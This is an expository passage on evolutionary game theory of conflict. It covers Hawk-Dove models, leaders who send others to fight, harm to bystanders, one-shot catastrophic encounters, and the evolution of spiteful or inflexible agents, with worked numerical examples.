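A long future can make rivals less careful, contrary to what these examples suggest, if they cannot make complete, lasting agreements. In the model in McBride and Skaperdas (2014), *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, open conflict becomes more likely as the future becomes more important. A laboratory experiment confirmed the prediction.

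For example, two states might contest a prize worth 10 a year. If they settle, each gets 4 a year, because both have to keep paying for armies. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning. The winner gets 4 in the first year and 10 in every later year, while the loser gets nothing.

| Years that matter | Total from settling | Expected total from fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
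| 10 | 40 | 47 |

In this example, the winner of a war controls the prize in all later years, so a longer future makes victory more valuable. In the earlier example, the animal that retreated kept the rest of its life. A valuable future restrains a contestant only if giving way would leave it enough of that future.

### Leaders who don't fight

In the standard Hawk and Dove model, a Hawk that starts a fight risks injury itself, but a leader can send others to fight. Sankey, Hunt and colleagues, in *Leaders of war*, describe a version of the model by Johnstone and co-workers in which leaders decide whether their groups fight. Leaders start more wars if they receive an unusually large share of the reward or face an unusually small share of the danger.

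Johnstone and colleagues tested this idea on banded mongooses, small African carnivores that live in groups. Dominant females seem to lead their groups into fights so that they can mate with males from rival groups, while the males who follow them face the danger. Researchers attributed 34 deaths in 13 groups over about 20 years to such conflicts, including four on the winning side.

The main Hawk and Dove example shows how this changes selection. Suppose two groups fight over a prize of 10, and the losing group suffers 50 in injuries. Each group loses 20 on average. If a leader takes 30 percent of any prize but suffers only 5 percent of any injuries, the leader gains 3 from victory and loses 2.5 from defeat. The leader therefore gains 0.25 on average from a fight, while the followers lose 20.25. If selection acts on leaders' own payoffs, every leader becomes a Hawk. If leaders suffered 20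 percent of the injuries instead, only 30 percent of them would be Hawks.

Sankey and colleagues built a broader model in which followers can evolve to fight less. Each simulation began with 200 groups of 20 animals and ran for 20,000 rounds. Animals inherited how readily they started fights as leader, and how hard they fought as leader or follower. Those that fought hardest were the most likely to die.

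Leaders who started wars but did little of the fighting evolved when groups were small, few animals moved between groups and groups met often. The opposite conditions favoured "heroic" leaders, who fought harder than their followers. Conditions that favoured heroic leaders and less active followers also made it easier for populations to become peaceful, as we would expect if war is less attractive to leaders who risk their own lives.

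Leaders differ in how much of the fighting they do themselves. In several primate species, high-ranking animals contribute most to fights between groups. In the US military, the risk of combat injury falls as rank rises. But a leader who avoids the fighting may still suffer from a defeat, because a weakened group is less able to win future conflicts.

The simulation also restores the population to a stable size after every round, so the whole population can never die out, even though groups within it can. The model can therefore show which leaders spread through repeated wars, but not what happens if one war destroys everyone.

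### Harm to bystanders

Harm to bystanders does not make Hawks rarer if it falls equally on Hawks and Doves, so the outcome depends on how much of the harm the fighters themselves suffer. Suppose every fight does 1,000 units of harm and the prize is worth 10. The table shows the mix of Hawks and Doves that a large population settles into when different fractions of that harm fall on the fighters.

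| Harm that falls on the fighters | Share of Hawks | Meetings that end in a fight | Average total loss per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 2% | 50% | 25% | 250 |
| 1% or less | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |

A fight does the same total damage in every row, but when less of it falls on the fighters, Hawks become more common and fights more frequent. The average loss never exceeds the prize in the original model, but in the last row it is a hundred times the prize.

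The calculation assumes that bystanders can't respond. If they could punish the fighters or make them pay for the damage, fighting would become less attractive again.

### Stubborn agents who avoid each other

The standard model also assumes that agents meet at random and can't recognise a Hawk before a fight. Suppose instead that two Hawks recognise each other in 90 percent of their meetings and both walk away with nothing. With a prize of 10 and an injury cost of 50, let *p* be the share of Hawks. The population settles when

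10(1 − *p*) = 0.1 × 40 × *p*,

where the left side is proportional to what a Hawk gains from Doves and the right side to what it loses in fights with other Hawks. The share of Hawks rises from 20 percent to about 71 percent.

Fights become slightly more common, rising from 4 to about 5 percent of meetings, because there are now so many more Hawks, even though they avoid 90 percent of fights. In another 46 percent of meetings, two Hawks walk away and neither gets the prize. The average payoff per animal falls from 4 to 1.4.

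If recognition never fails, it eliminates fights, but Hawks then take over the whole population and nobody gets the prize. Partial recognition also made matters worse in the earlier example, where the threatener could identify most, but not all, of the targets that would refuse.

### One decisive encounter

Selection can make stubborn agents rarer only through repeated encounters. If there is only one encounter, its outcome depends on the agents that exist at the time. Much smaller conflicts in the past may have shaped their temperament.

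In the earlier example of the new weapon, losses jumped and then fell as Hawks became rarer, but a single encounter leaves no time for that adjustment. If 83 percent of a population are Hawks because injuries used to do only slightly more harm than the prize was worth, two random members who meet in a conflict have a 69 percent chance of fighting. If a fight would now do 1,000 in harm, the expected loss is about 694.

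Repeated encounters can't limit stubbornness if the first clash destroys everyone. If 20 percent of agents are Hawks and all agents pair at random, two Hawks will clash in 4 percent of meetings on average. Over 50 meetings, the chance of at least one clash is about 87 percent.

Until that happens, stubbornness looks like the better strategy. In a population that still exists, no two Hawks have ever fought, so every Hawk has met only Doves and won the prize each time. Doves have received half the prize when they met each other and nothing when they met Hawks. If agents copy the most successful strategy they have seen, Hawks become more common and ruin becomes more likely, because no survivor has seen the losses that would have made Hawks less attractive.

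Selection could still act between populations if there were many separate ones. Those with fewer Hawks would survive longer and might settle places where others had died out. This would not protect any particular population, and it could not happen if there were only one.

Selection also needs variation. In the Hawk and Dove model, Doves can return after becoming rare because mutation or imitation produces new ones. But if the only survivors of a conflict are a few Hawks who cannot change, and who live indefinitely or copy themselves perfectly, no Doves will ever appear for selection to favour, even if Doves would do better. A lone survivor would have nobody left to fight, but it would keep its inflexible demand and could clash with the next rival it met.

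### Outsiders who benefit from a clash

When two stubborn rivals hurt each other, a third party can end up ahead of both without fighting. If two Hawks and a Dove all meet each other, with a prize of 10 and an injury cost of 50, each Hawk averages −20 from their fight and takes 10 from the Dove, for a total of −10. The Dove gets 0, the highest total of the three. Because outsiders gain this advantage, the injury cost must be lower for Hawks to take over a larger group.

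The presence of outsiders also restrains players in Konrad and Morath's model. A player that rejects a peaceful division may hurt its opponent, but both fall behind everyone who stayed out of the fight. This matters more as the number of outsiders grows. In a very large population, evolutionarily stable players accept the same divisions as players who maximise their own payoffs.

This restraint works only if the outsiders escape serious harm. If the fight between the two Hawks also did 15 in damage to the Dove, the Dove would end up with −15, less than either Hawk. With only two agents, or in a war that would destroy everyone, there is no outsider left to benefit.

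### Learning by foresight

Agents may also avoid a clash because they can foresee how it would end. Foresight can reverse the two-agent result, in which a Dove always does worse than a Hawk. Suppose a prize adds 10 to an agent's payoff and an injury subtracts 1,000. Two Hawks who fight then average −495 each. An agent that knows its opponent is a Hawk does 495 better on average by giving way, and it has no reason to care that its opponent ends up 10 ahead. This works even in a single encounter, provided that the agent learns about its opponent before committing itself.

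But selection doesn't always favour agents that think ahead. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton compared agents that reason about their opponents with agents that always take the same action. They assumed that reasoning takes more time and energy than repeating one action. If agents play only one kind of game, agents with a fixed action can win because of this difference. If they play many different games, having a separate rule for each one can take more time and energy than reasoning, and agents that reason can be stable again.

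A fixed action need not be aggressive. In the games that DiGiovanni and colleagues studied, the fixed action that wins is the equilibrium choice of players who care only about their own payoffs. Agents that always take it are inflexible, but their actions are compatible with each other.

Agents that reason can also evolve to be spiteful. In one type of game, each player chooses how much of an activity to do, and more activity by one player harms the other. Suppose that a player who chooses *a* when its rival chooses *b* earns

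*a* × (12 − *a* − *b*).

Two players who care only about their own earnings each choose 4 and earn 16. If players can see each other's preferences and always respond rationally to them, selection favours players who treat every point their rival gains as a loss of a third of a point. Two such players each choose 4.5 and earn 13.5. Both would do better if neither were spiteful, but if only one gave up its spite, it would earn about 13 and its rival about 17.3.
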